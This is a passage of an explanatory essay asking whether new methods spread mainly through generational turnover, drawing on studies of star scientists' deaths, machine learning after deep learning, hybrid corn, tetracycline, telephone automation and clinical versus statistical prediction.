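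The growth in the star's subfields came mostly from scientists who had made their careers elsewhere and had published little or nothing in the area. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer literature, mostly from outside the subfield, and relied less on the star's papers. Researchers who had already published heavily in these subfields wrote no more than before, and only about 1 percent of the papers came from people publishing for the first time.

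This is an unusual kind of turnover, because no younger cohort with different training replaces the leader who dies. The people with new ideas were already around and could in principle have entered the field while the leader was alive.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the stars had power over grants or journals that they could have used to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH panel that judges grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Six people can't account for a pattern across thousands of subfields, and leaving them out hardly changes the results.

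Azoulay and colleagues think instead that the mere prospect of competing with a star puts outsiders off. A cell biologist with an idea about yeast spores, for example, would need a year or two to learn the area. Her paper would then compete with those from the area's best-known laboratory, and its readers would be researchers who agreed long ago on which questions matter and how to study them. So she works on one of her other ideas, even though nobody has turned her away. When the star dies, the yeast idea becomes more worth pursuing.

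If this is right, the effect should be largest for the most formidable stars, and it is. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 percent for the rest. When the researchers divided the stars by funding, the increases were 18 percent for the better funded and 1 percent for the others.

The evidence for deterrence is still indirect, since nobody asked the people who stayed away why they did. A famous scientist could also obstruct a field without sitting on a panel or holding an editorship, by reviewing dozens of papers a year harshly as an anonymous journal referee. Publication records would not reveal this, so the figures are stronger evidence against formal control than against obstruction in general.

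A star scientist's collaborators may make it harder for newcomers to enter a subfield even after the star dies. Among the more highly cited stars, newcomers' papers rose by 19 percent after the death where the star's co-authors held a small share of the subfield's NIH funding, and by 9 percent where they held a large share. The rise also tended to be larger where few of the co-authors had sat on grant panels, and where the subfield's members were less inclined to write only with one another.

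These are only correlations. The stars' deaths were more or less random, but their having powerful friends was not, and close-knit subfields may differ from loose ones in many other ways. Several of the differences could also be due to chance, and the pattern mostly disappears among less cited stars. In the working-paper version of the study, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) found that newcomers' papers increased more after a less cited star's death if the star had co-authors on grant panels, which is the opposite of what gatekeeping would predict.

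If deterrence works this way, it would be hard to notice when the newcomer is an AI program, because there may be no refusals to count. A hospital's most respected pharmacologist may never object to a dosing program, but her colleagues may still not propose one because they expect to lose the argument.

### What collaborators lose

Star scientists also help their collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 co-authors of 112 stars who had died suddenly. These co-authors' output, weighted by journal influence, was 5 to 8 percent lower than that of similar scientists whose star collaborator lived, and the loss was lasting. It was largest for co-authors early in their careers, and there was no loss for those more than twenty-five years into theirs.

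The researchers looked for signs that the co-authors had lost a patron and found few. Co-authors lost no more if their star had connections to grant panels or had trained them. Those working on problems most like the star's lost the most, about 12 percent. Co-authors also lost more than average if their star was heavily cited, but not if the star was heavily funded. This suggests that they had mainly lost a source of ideas.

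The later study's 20.7 percent fall covers only papers in the star's own subfields, while the 5 to 8 percent fall covers everything the co-authors wrote. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many co-authors moved to other subjects and kept publishing.

A leading scientist therefore speeds up some colleagues' work while keeping others out of the field. If the scientist left early, those kept out would gain and the colleagues who had been helped would lose, and it isn't obvious that the field would benefit overall.

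### Would retirement do the same?

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) have been more careful about their star-death study than the many people who cite it as proof that Planck was right. In the abstract of a July 2015 draft, they answered the question in their title with "Sort of." In the later working paper, they wrote that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", but they left that judgement out of the published abstract.

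Most of the effect came from stars who died fairly young. According to the working paper, non-collaborators' papers rose by 11 percent after the death of a star under 61, but by only 1 percent after the death of an older one. The estimates are imprecise enough that the difference might be chance, but if it is real, it weakens the case that retirements open up a field. Ordinary retirement is much more like a death at 70 than one at 52. A scientist who dies at 52 may have had fifteen years of dominance to come, while one who dies at 70 would soon have stepped back anyway, and outsiders may already have begun to plan for it.

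The result also depends on how the star died. Sudden deaths are the better test, because a star with a long illness has time to prepare successors. The number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent after expected deaths, but by less than 3 percent after sudden ones, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only papers in the top 1 percent by citations increased as much after sudden deaths as after expected ones, rising by more than a third in both cases.

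The estimated rise also depends on the method. When Azoulay and colleagues combined all of a star's subfields, the rise was 28 percent instead of 8.6. When they used just one matched subfield for each bereaved one, it was 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect and the finding about highly cited papers are more reliable than any single percentage.

The newcomers' total output of papers and grants stayed level, so their additional work in the dead star's subfields replaced work on other subjects. Research changed direction a little but did not speed up. The subfields that gained most had been losing momentum in the years before the death, so the move may well have been worthwhile, but nobody knows what the newcomers would otherwise have discovered.

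The newcomers also did not overturn the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues scored the papers on a version of the disruption index and found an increase only among those with middling scores, and none among the most disruptive. The index has weaknesses, so this is not strong evidence on its own. But it fits with the finding that the newcomers worked on questions that researchers in the subfield had been asking all along.

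In the published article, Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. They say that a leader who keeps outsiders away may help a young field settle on shared methods and build on them, and that the hope of leading a field may persuade people to take risks. They also warn against applying the results outside the life sciences. For example, where research depends on very expensive equipment, the rules for access probably favour insiders when a leader goes.

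The newcomers were also disproportionately likely to become stars. "The blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow," Azoulay told the American Economic Association. If he is right, a field can remain about as closed as before even as its leading scientists die.

### Machine learning after 2012

Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, changed much faster than any of these subfields. Until about 2012 most of its researchers used relatively simple statistical methods. Neural networks, which pass data through layers of adjustable numbers, were decades old, but most researchers thought them impractical and theoretically inelegant. In December 2012 the developers of a neural network called AlexNet presented it at a leading conference now called NeurIPS. AlexNet made far fewer mistakes than earlier programs in recognising what photographs showed.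 Others could test the claim for themselves, as Rubens had done overnight with the radiation law. Over the following decade deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, came to dominate the field.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examined how established researchers responded. The study identified the 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, the other leading conference, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at both until 2022. On average these researchers were more than ten years into their careers when the change came.

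Bao and colleagues measured *persistence*, meaning how closely the papers a person published in a given year resembled that person's earlier ones. They used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, then compared the lists to produce scores from 0 to 100, which averaged about 41. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year, also from 0 to 100.

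The main analysis compares different years of the same person's career, allowing for the calendar year, how well the person had done the year before, and the number and standing of co-authors. Before 2013, persistence, or sticking to familiar work, had no measurable connection with impact. Afterwards, ten extra points of persistence went with a fall of about 1.8 points in citation rank and about 0.28 more papers a year.

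The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, but by 2022 it had reached about 2.8 points of rank for every ten points of persistence. On average, then, a researcher who carried on as usual in 2014 would have seen no sign of it in their citations at the time.

People who had published more in the previous year stayed closer to their old subjects, as did those in large or long-standing teams. Bao and colleagues describe this as slower adaptation by previously successful scientists, but success here mostly means output. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while a move from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with only one and a half. The most prolific researchers may also have had good reason to keep to their subjects, since familiar work kept producing papers and they had the most to lose by stopping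 to learn something new. Age had little to do with it, since citation rank was almost unrelated to the number of years since a researcher's first publication.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Scientists choose whether to change direction, and those who moved furthest may have had the most transferable skills. The researchers also paired 926 persistent scientists with 926 flexible ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent ones ranked about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance, although this test is less sensitive than the year-by-year comparison. Even the full model accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in impact.

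Fashion explains part of the penalty, since someone who keeps working on a declining topic will both look persistent and lose citations. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. Quality is harder to separate from taste, because the people who reviewed and cited these papers had turned to deep learning and may have undervalued good work of another kind.

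Persistent researchers also did not necessarily resist deep learning. The measure compares people with their own past, so someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would score as highly persistent. There are hints of this in the results. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning published more after 2013 than those whose work was further from it, and seem to have changed direction slightly less. The average penalty therefore mixes people whom the field had left behind with some who had been right all along, and may understate the penalty for the first group.

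### Change while the incumbents stayed

Bao and colleagues contrast machine learning with the life sciences, where the deaths of star scientists made room for others. In machine learning, established researchers stayed, but room opened up because much of what they knew had lost its value.

Some established researchers led the shift to deep learning themselves. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to the field. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted a paper to its first meeting, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and more than three-quarters of the accepted papers. These early adopters were already established, as were the first geologists to accept that continents move.

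Topics at the older conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, then grew steadily more like those at ICLR, as Bao and colleagues found by extracting keywords from the abstracts at all three. They can't tell whether reviewers changed what they accepted or authors changed what they submitted. Either way, researchers who wanted to keep publishing at the older conferences increasingly found themselves among people doing deep learning.

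Some of the researchers did leave. In 2012, 1,398 of them published at NeurIPS or ICML. Only 588 did in 2015, and the number had recovered only to 841 by 2022. Part of the fall results from how the sample was chosen, because everyone in it had to have published by 2012 and many would have appeared only once or twice anyway. Those who stopped publishing at these two conferences may also have stayed in the profession.

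The people who left tended to be less productive, less cited and slightly more junior than those who stayed. Once Bao and colleagues allowed for these differences, persistence did not predict who would leave. The departures make the penalty less certain. It would be slightly larger than the main estimate if everyone who left had continued at their previous level of impact, and it would vanish if all of them had fallen to zero impact, though the researchers consider the second assumption implausible.

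Deep learning is also only one case, and it moved unusually fast. Companies pushed it forward, and the field publishes mainly through conferences, so new results spread in months. Bao and colleagues expect that persistence would do less harm, and do it more gradually, in fields that rely on journals with long review times.

They also didn't work out how much of the field's shift came from incumbents who changed and how much from newcomers already trained in deep learning, so one can't conclude that incumbents account for most of it. Retirement can't explain much of the shift, because few people in mid-career in 2012 would have reached retirement age by 2022. But newcomers can transform a growing field without anyone leaving. Suppose the hospital department with ten doctors, two of whom follow the dosing program, adds twenty recruits who all follow it. The share who follow it rises from 20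 percent to 73 percent, although none of the original ten has retired or changed their mind.

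## What has delayed new methods in medicine, farming and industry?

Scientists who take up a new theory mainly have to convince other scientists, but a farmer has to pay for new seed, and a company that installs a new machine may have to change its prices, staff and customers' habits. In the best-studied cases, the longest delays came from expenses and changes like these, or from methods that did not yet work well in places that were slow to adopt them. Older people were also sometimes slower to adopt new methods, and the clearest signs of this come from medicine.

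### The S-shaped curve

The share of people using a new method usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, described each curve by its start date, slope and ceiling. On his scale, a slope of 1 means use takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling, and a slope of 0.5 means it takes eight.

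One explanation for the shape is that people learn from one another. If p is the share who use the method, and people switch after contact with users, then growth depends on how many users there are and how many people are left to persuade:

dp/dt = b × p × (1 − p)

Here b is the slope. If b is 1, use grows at 9 percentage points a year when a tenth of people have switched, 25 points when half have, and 9 points again when nine-tenths have.

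The other explanation is that the method becomes worthwhile for different people at different times. Suppose the price of a machine falls by the same amount every year, and most buyers would pay about the same amount for it, while a few would pay much more or much less. A few people buy early, many buy as the price falls past what most would pay, and the last few buy when it is much lower. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) point out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that this produces the same S-shaped curve even if the buyers never speak to each other.

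The shape of the adoption curve therefore cannot show why people switched, but a fast enough rise can rule out turnover as the only cause. If careers last forty years, about one person in forty leaves each year. Even if every newcomer used the method, turnover alone would take about thirty years to raise its use from 12 to 88 percent.

### Hybrid corn

Farmers in Iowa switched to hybrid corn much faster than that. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of maize, and it yields more than seed from wind-pollinated plants. The gain fades in the next generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. Hybrids covered 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5 percent in 1943, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008). Unless farmers were leaving the land several times faster than one in forty a year, most of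 that change came from people who were already farming.

The sociologist Bryce Ryan wanted to know how Iowa farmers had come to switch to hybrid corn. He assigned his assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around the small communities of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross called the spread of the seed extremely rapid, but some farmers had started at least ten years before others. Farmers had usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, and neighbours had done most to persuade them to try it. Early and late adopters also differed in age and social status.

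Griliches studied why some regions adopted hybrid corn faster than others. Parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Southern farmers had to wait for suitable seed, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate and soil, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Across the country, the date when an area reached 10 percent closely matched the date when hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in local records, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Seed companies had gone first to the places where they expected to sell the most.

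Once good seed was available, farmers switched fastest where it was most profitable. Griliches took the gain in yield to be 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere. A 15 percent gain adds six bushels an acre on land that yields 40, but only three on land that yields 20. Profit also explained much of the difference in how far use eventually spread. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, it levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land.

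In reply to the sociologists, Griliches accepted that personality, education and status might determine which farmer switches first. But he thought these traits varied too little from one region to another to explain the pace, and he tried and failed to explain differences between states by their living standards. He admitted that the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate, because poor people and poor corn tend to be found in the same places. If he was right, and age works like these other traits, older farmers could be the last to switch in every county without much affecting how long a state takes.

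Sutch doubts that early hybrid seed was profitable even in Iowa. In official trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded only about 9 percent more than ordinary corn, which meant fewer than four extra bushels an acre for a typical farmer and perhaps six for a very good one. Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to break even. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents a bushel, fewer than four would have covered the cost of the seed.

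If the seed didn't pay, farmers must have had another reason to buy it. Sutch credits promotion, much of it by Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company and became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. The company's salesmen gave hesitant farmers enough seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. The Department of Agriculture also publicised hybrids while Wallace kept his financial interest in the company.

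In the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, and farmers could see the difference in their neighbors' fields. The next year, hybrids' share of the corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois.

Weak early results therefore probably account for much of the delay in Iowa, and a lack of suitable seed for most of it in the South. Farmers' interests also played some part. Many took pride in choosing the best ears to save for seed, and hybrids made that skill useless. Seed companies may have had to spend a few years winning these farmers over, but the reluctance did not last long once the yields were plainly better.

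### A new antibiotic

In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. They asked doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice or discussion, and used prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Their book became the standard evidence that new methods spread from colleague to colleague.

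Van den Bulte and Lilien thought that doctors had little need for their colleagues' advice about tetracycline. The drug closely resembled antibiotics they already used, had fewer side effects and cost no more. A doctor could soon see whether it had worked. Lederle, the first company to sell it, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, on top of visits by its salesmen.

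Doctors who hear the same sales pitch may start prescribing a drug at the same time without influencing one another. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. To separate the effect of marketing from the influence of other doctors, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three magazines that doctors read, and assumed that an advertisement lost a quarter of its remaining effect each month. They then estimated each doctor's chance of starting to prescribe the drug in a given month.

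When the model left out advertising, doctors whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting as doctors with no such contacts. When it included advertising, that effect disappeared, while Lederle's marketing had a clear effect. But advertising and the number of adopters rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so their effects are hard to separate. The doctors' own accounts also suggest that colleagues may have had some influence. Salesmen were the first source of information for 52 percent of the doctors and the last for only 5 percent, while colleagues were the first for 10 percent and the last for 28 percent.

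Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had earlier concluded from the same data that contagion was not the main reason tetracycline spread. Contagion seems to matter elsewhere, though. Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found it in a later case after allowing for marketing, and heavy users of the product influenced others more. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007) found that doctors respected for their use of technology affect what their colleagues choose. A respected senior doctor can therefore speed up a new method as well as delay it.

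Age affected how soon doctors prescribed tetracycline. Van den Bulte and Lilien sorted doctors into six groups by how long ago they had graduated. Their estimates imply that in any month the odds of adopting were about 60 percent lower for the oldest group than for the third-youngest, and about 30 percent lower for the youngest. Attitude mattered at least as much. Doctors who thought it more important to keep up with science than to spend more time with patients had about three times the others' odds of adopting.

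But 105 of the 121 doctors in the analysis had adopted the drug within seventeen months. Older doctors took months longer, and hardly anyone can have retired in that time. The drug was a cheap, familiar kind of product with visible results and a large sales force, so adoption was quick and age could account for very little delay.

### Doctors' years in practice

Age looks more important in research on the general quality of medical care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed research published since 1966 and reported evidence that doctors who have practised for longer tend to provide worse care.

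Planck's principle could explain this. If quality means following current standards, and doctors keep practising roughly as they were taught, those who trained longest ago will look worst, and quality will improve mainly as they retire. But older doctors may have changed their practice many times and be only a few years behind, in which case retirement would matter much less. A comparison of older and younger doctors at one date fits both explanations.

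Research on episiotomy, a cut that enlarges the vaginal opening during childbirth, offers a better test because it tracks what individual doctors do over time. Trials published from 1984 onwards found that making the cut routinely did not benefit mothers or babies. Howard and Hockenberry (2014), in *Cognitive Inertia and Technological Abandonment in Medicine*, used Pennsylvania hospital records to measure how often individual doctors still made the cut between 1994 and 2010. They report that doctors' beliefs persisted despite contrary evidence, which they call cognitive inertia.

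Hospital records don't show what doctors believed, though. A doctor may accept the trials and still go on cutting because she has always managed births that way. The evidence is also much harder to see firsthand than a field of healthy corn in a drought. A doctor who makes the cut in every birth never sees how those births would have gone without it, and no salesman tries to persuade her to do less. Doctors may be slow to give up a useless procedure because nothing in their daily work shows them it is useless.

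Age can't fully explain the delay either. In a separate presentation, *Inertia in physicians practice patterns* (2014), Howard pointed out that medical practice varies widely between regions and hospitals as well as between doctors. Some of that variation presumably reflects local habits, which young doctors pick up when they arrive. A hospital could therefore replace its entire staff over thirty years and keep making the same mistake.

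### Ninety years of telephone operators

In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting calls meant for him to her husband. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

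Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examined why AT&T took almost ninety years to automate call switching. The company had plenty of money, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. It held off at first because the machines saved little money and gave no better service than the operators, who were fast and accurate. AT&T did not begin advising its regional companies to install automatic switches in large cities until 1917.

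By then AT&T had built its whole business around operators. They helped callers who didn't know a number, timed the calls and wrote the billing tickets. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until someone thought of printing letters next to the digits. Dialling also required new telephones and directories, new ways to reach emergency services, and sometimes new buildings. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. The company also had to teach the public to dial, through newspaper announcements, films and demonstrations, and some customers resented doing the operator's work.

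Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can make automation unprofitable. A company carries out several activities, each with a task of its own, and one shared task enters all of them. At AT&T the shared task was connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

g = 1 − (α/2)(s + t) − βm

Here s is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and t is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α. The last term is the benefit of a good fit, where m is 1 if both tasks use the same technology and 0 if they don't, and β is the value of the match.

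Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. If the company automates only the shared task, it saves 0.1 on labour but loses the match, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65, but it has to pay for new equipment in every activity as well as for the switch. A manager who decides against installing only the switch is therefore right, even though the switch does the shared task more cheaply than an operator.

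This helps to explain the thirty years before 1919, but not the sixty years after it. Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of towns to explain the later period. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or 4,950 for a village with 100 telephones and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. One operator could handle a village's calls, but manual switching became unmanageable in big cities. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked between 101 and 500 and 7 percent of the rest.

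Size may not be the full explanation, because some small independent companies had bought Strowger's machines for rural exchanges decades earlier, when they found it hard to keep operators on duty around the clock. They may have had less to rebuild. Much of the history also comes from AT&T's own records, and a company's engineers are likely to give technical reasons for a delay even if stubborn managers contributed to it. The regional managers did doubt that the machines would be reliable or save money, and head office had to persuade them.

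Retirement is still a poor explanation. Anyone running a telephone company in 1889 had surely left by 1930, when the dial had reached about a third of AT&T's system, and most of the next generation had gone by the time the last exchange changed over. The change was also slow in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, so the delay was not specific to one company or to American regulation. Britain replaced its manual exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991.

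### Computers at work

The need for similar changes often delayed the use of computers. When the US Internal Revenue Service began to process tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers, move work from local branches to central offices and reorganise its staff. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed inventory software, trained employees and suppliers willing to print the codes. Feigenbaum and Gross cite earlier research which found that firms that used computers productively had also changed how they organised work.

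In cases like these, replacing old clerks who disliked computers with young ones who liked them would have made little difference to the start date, since no clerk could issue every taxpayer with a number. Retraining the existing clerks would not have been enough either. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between *point solutions*, which fit into the existing way of working, and *system solutions*, which require a new one. But a bank can add a point solution, such as a program that flags suspicious payments, without changing much else, and there the attitudes of the people who use it could well set the pace.

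How much a hospital must change to use the dosing program depends on what the program does. If it suggests a dose on a screen that the doctor already uses, she can start following it right away. If it sets doses without her, the hospital may also have to change how nurses give drugs, how the pharmacy checks them and who is responsible for mistakes. Doctors might then seem to be resisting the program when the hospital has not yet made the changes they need to rely on it.

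### What the operators lost

When a city switched to dial service, the number of telephone operators there fell by nearly half. AT&T hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and employed fewer electricians. The workforce changed because the company had decided to automate, so this turnover did not set the pace of automation.

In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to follow the women who had worked the switchboards. Ten years later, these women were more likely than similar women to have lower-paid work or no job. Young women who came of age after the change were no less likely to have jobs than before, because clerical and service work had grown. Nearly all of the loss therefore fell on existing operators, who had good reason to oppose the change.

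The operators' unions argued against AT&T's executives at congressional hearings, but the operators had no say in whether their exchange switched to dial service. Professionals often have a say in such changes. A doctor may be the one who decides whether to follow the dosing program that would make her skill less valuable, so her interests could delay the change far more than the operators' did.

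## Did experts give way when statistical rules outperformed them?

Most experts did not give way while the decision was still theirs to make. Since the 1920s researchers have compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules have nearly always done as well or better. Many psychologists and recruiters still rely on judgement, although almost everyone who was practising when the evidence first appeared has since retired. But American mortgage lenders moved most of their lending onto such rules in less than ten years, after the companies that bought their loans changed the terms. Statistical rules are the closest precedent for handing decisions to AI, because they compete directly with a professional's own answer.

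### Two ways to make a prediction

In *clinical prediction*, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. The term covers predictions by recruiters and parole boards as well as doctors. In *statistical prediction*, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always produce the same answer.

The simplest rules just count. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to the sociologist Burgess, who in 1928 studied 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and relied on expert opinion to say which were good signs. If x is 1 for a good sign and 0 otherwise,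 a prisoner's score is

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁

A prisoner's score is the number of good signs they have, with every sign counting equally. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this score at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Other rules give some facts more weight than others. In 1943 Sarbin predicted first-year college grades with the formula

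grade = a + b × (aptitude test score) + c × (high school record)

where a, b and c come from the results of earlier students. College counsellors had both of these numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home life and an interview. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men.

### What the comparisons found

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after correcting for one study that he had wrongly scored in the clinicians' favor. By 1989, when Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the subject in the journal *Science*, there were nearly 100 studies, with much the same result.

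The fullest count is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour, from medical diagnosis to success in job training. Statistical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same studies counted 64 in which the rule was more accurate, 64 rough ties and 8 in which the clinicians were more accurate. It treated a study as a tie unless the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent of predictions correct. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they did not point to a kind of case that should be left to clinicians.

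These comparisons, if anything, favoured the clinicians. In most studies they had all the facts the rule used and others as well, and the rule never had more information than they did. Training and experience made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the rule.

The rules succeeded partly because people apply their own standards inconsistently. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he worked out a formula to imitate each clinician. Every formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The formulas weighted each test score the same way for every patient, but they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. Other researchers have repeated the result in 15 studies, though the gain is usually small.

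Any judgment of the experts who ignored the rules should consider how much more accurate the rules were. In nearly half the studies, a clinician who ignored the rule would have lost no accuracy, although the rule was usually cheaper. Even where the rule was more accurate, few clinicians could have noticed from their own patients. A clinician who is right half the time gets ten of twenty patients right, while a rule that is right 60 percent of the time gets twelve. To detect that difference, she would have to write down her predictions for several hundred patients, wait for the outcomes and compare the two.

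### Fifty years of newcomers

A psychologist who was 25 when Meehl's book came out was 80 in 2009. That year, *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (Vrieze and Grove, 2009) reported on 183 American clinical psychologists, 37 percent of those approached. Of these, 98 percent made predictions by judgement and 31 percent used a statistical method. The most common reason given for not using one was that the idea itself was misguided. Six years later, *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* (Fokkema, Smits and colleagues, 2015) still described statistical methods as not widely used in clinical practice.

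Judgement also remains common in hiring. For *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 93 people who made hiring decisions, nearly all of them German, and another 230 who were mostly American. In the first group, 87 percent usually used judgement to combine what they knew about applicants, as did 82 percent of the second. The average ages were 38 and 36, so most of these people were born decades after 1954.

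Neither sample is representative. More than half of the first group belonged to an online network for evidence-based hiring, which should have made them unusually open to rules. The researchers recruited the second group through a website for paid tasks. Only 7 percent of that group could correctly classify three simple examples as using judgement or a rule, even after reading an explanation, so some of those who said they used a rule probably didn't.

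The surveys give little support to the idea that older experts resist statistical rules while younger ones adopt them. In the first survey, years of hiring experience were almost unrelated to the use of rules. An earlier study of personnel managers, described by Neumann and colleagues, found that the more experienced managers had a slightly weaker preference for judgement. Reading academic research and holding a professional licence in assessment were better predictors than experience.

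In clinical psychology, the incumbents also taught the new generation, which Planck expected to grow up familiar with the new idea. Grove and Meehl thought poor education was the biggest single cause of resistance to statistical prediction. They estimated that no more than about two dozen American psychology departments strongly taught their clinical students to demand scientific proof, and wrote that many practitioners had never heard of the controversy. Vrieze and Grove found that how much a psychologist's graduate school had discussed statistical prediction accounted for nearly all the other relationships in their data. Turnover did not change the method, because each cohort learned it from the one before.

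Established professionals can still adopt a tool quickly when it doesn't affect their judgement. *Psychologists embrace AI, but concerns over safety intensify* (ICT&Health, 2025) reports that in an American Psychological Association survey of 1,742 psychologists, 56 percent had used AI in the past year, up from 29 percent in 2024. Retirement can explain hardly any of that rise. But only 8 percent used AI to support a diagnosis (Becker's Behavioral Health, *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*).

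### Testing the clinicians' reasons

Clinicians' best reason for trusting their own judgment over a formula concerned unusual cases. In Meehl's standard example, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he broke his leg this week and is in a hip cast. We should obviously ignore the formula. Clinicians argued that their patients often had similarly decisive circumstances that no formula had allowed for.

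Grove and Meehl answered with arithmetic. Suppose a psychologist and a rule each make a yes-or-no prediction about the same 100 patients and agree on 80. They are right equally often on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the psychologist is right on 12 of those and the rule on 8, she makes four more correct predictions overall. But clinicians almost never outperform the rule, so when they depart from it they must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

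This shows that clinicians' disagreements with rules don't improve predictions on average, but clinicians may still be able to spot a special circumstance, such as a broken leg, that a rule misses. Many disagreements come from the inconsistency that Goldberg found rather than from such circumstances, so the average could hide a few good exceptions. Grove and Meehl conceded this and suggested that clinicians might do best to follow the rule unless the case for an exception was very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

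A rule can include experts' impressions as long as someone records them, but a related argument against rules is that the important facts can't go into a formula. In Neumann and colleagues' first survey, the most common reason for not always using a rule, given by 35 percent, was that people could not or did not want to turn all their information into numbers. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock did use impressions. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' opinions, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45 percent, even though the staff had helped to judge the outcomes, which probably raised their own figure. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them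 badly.

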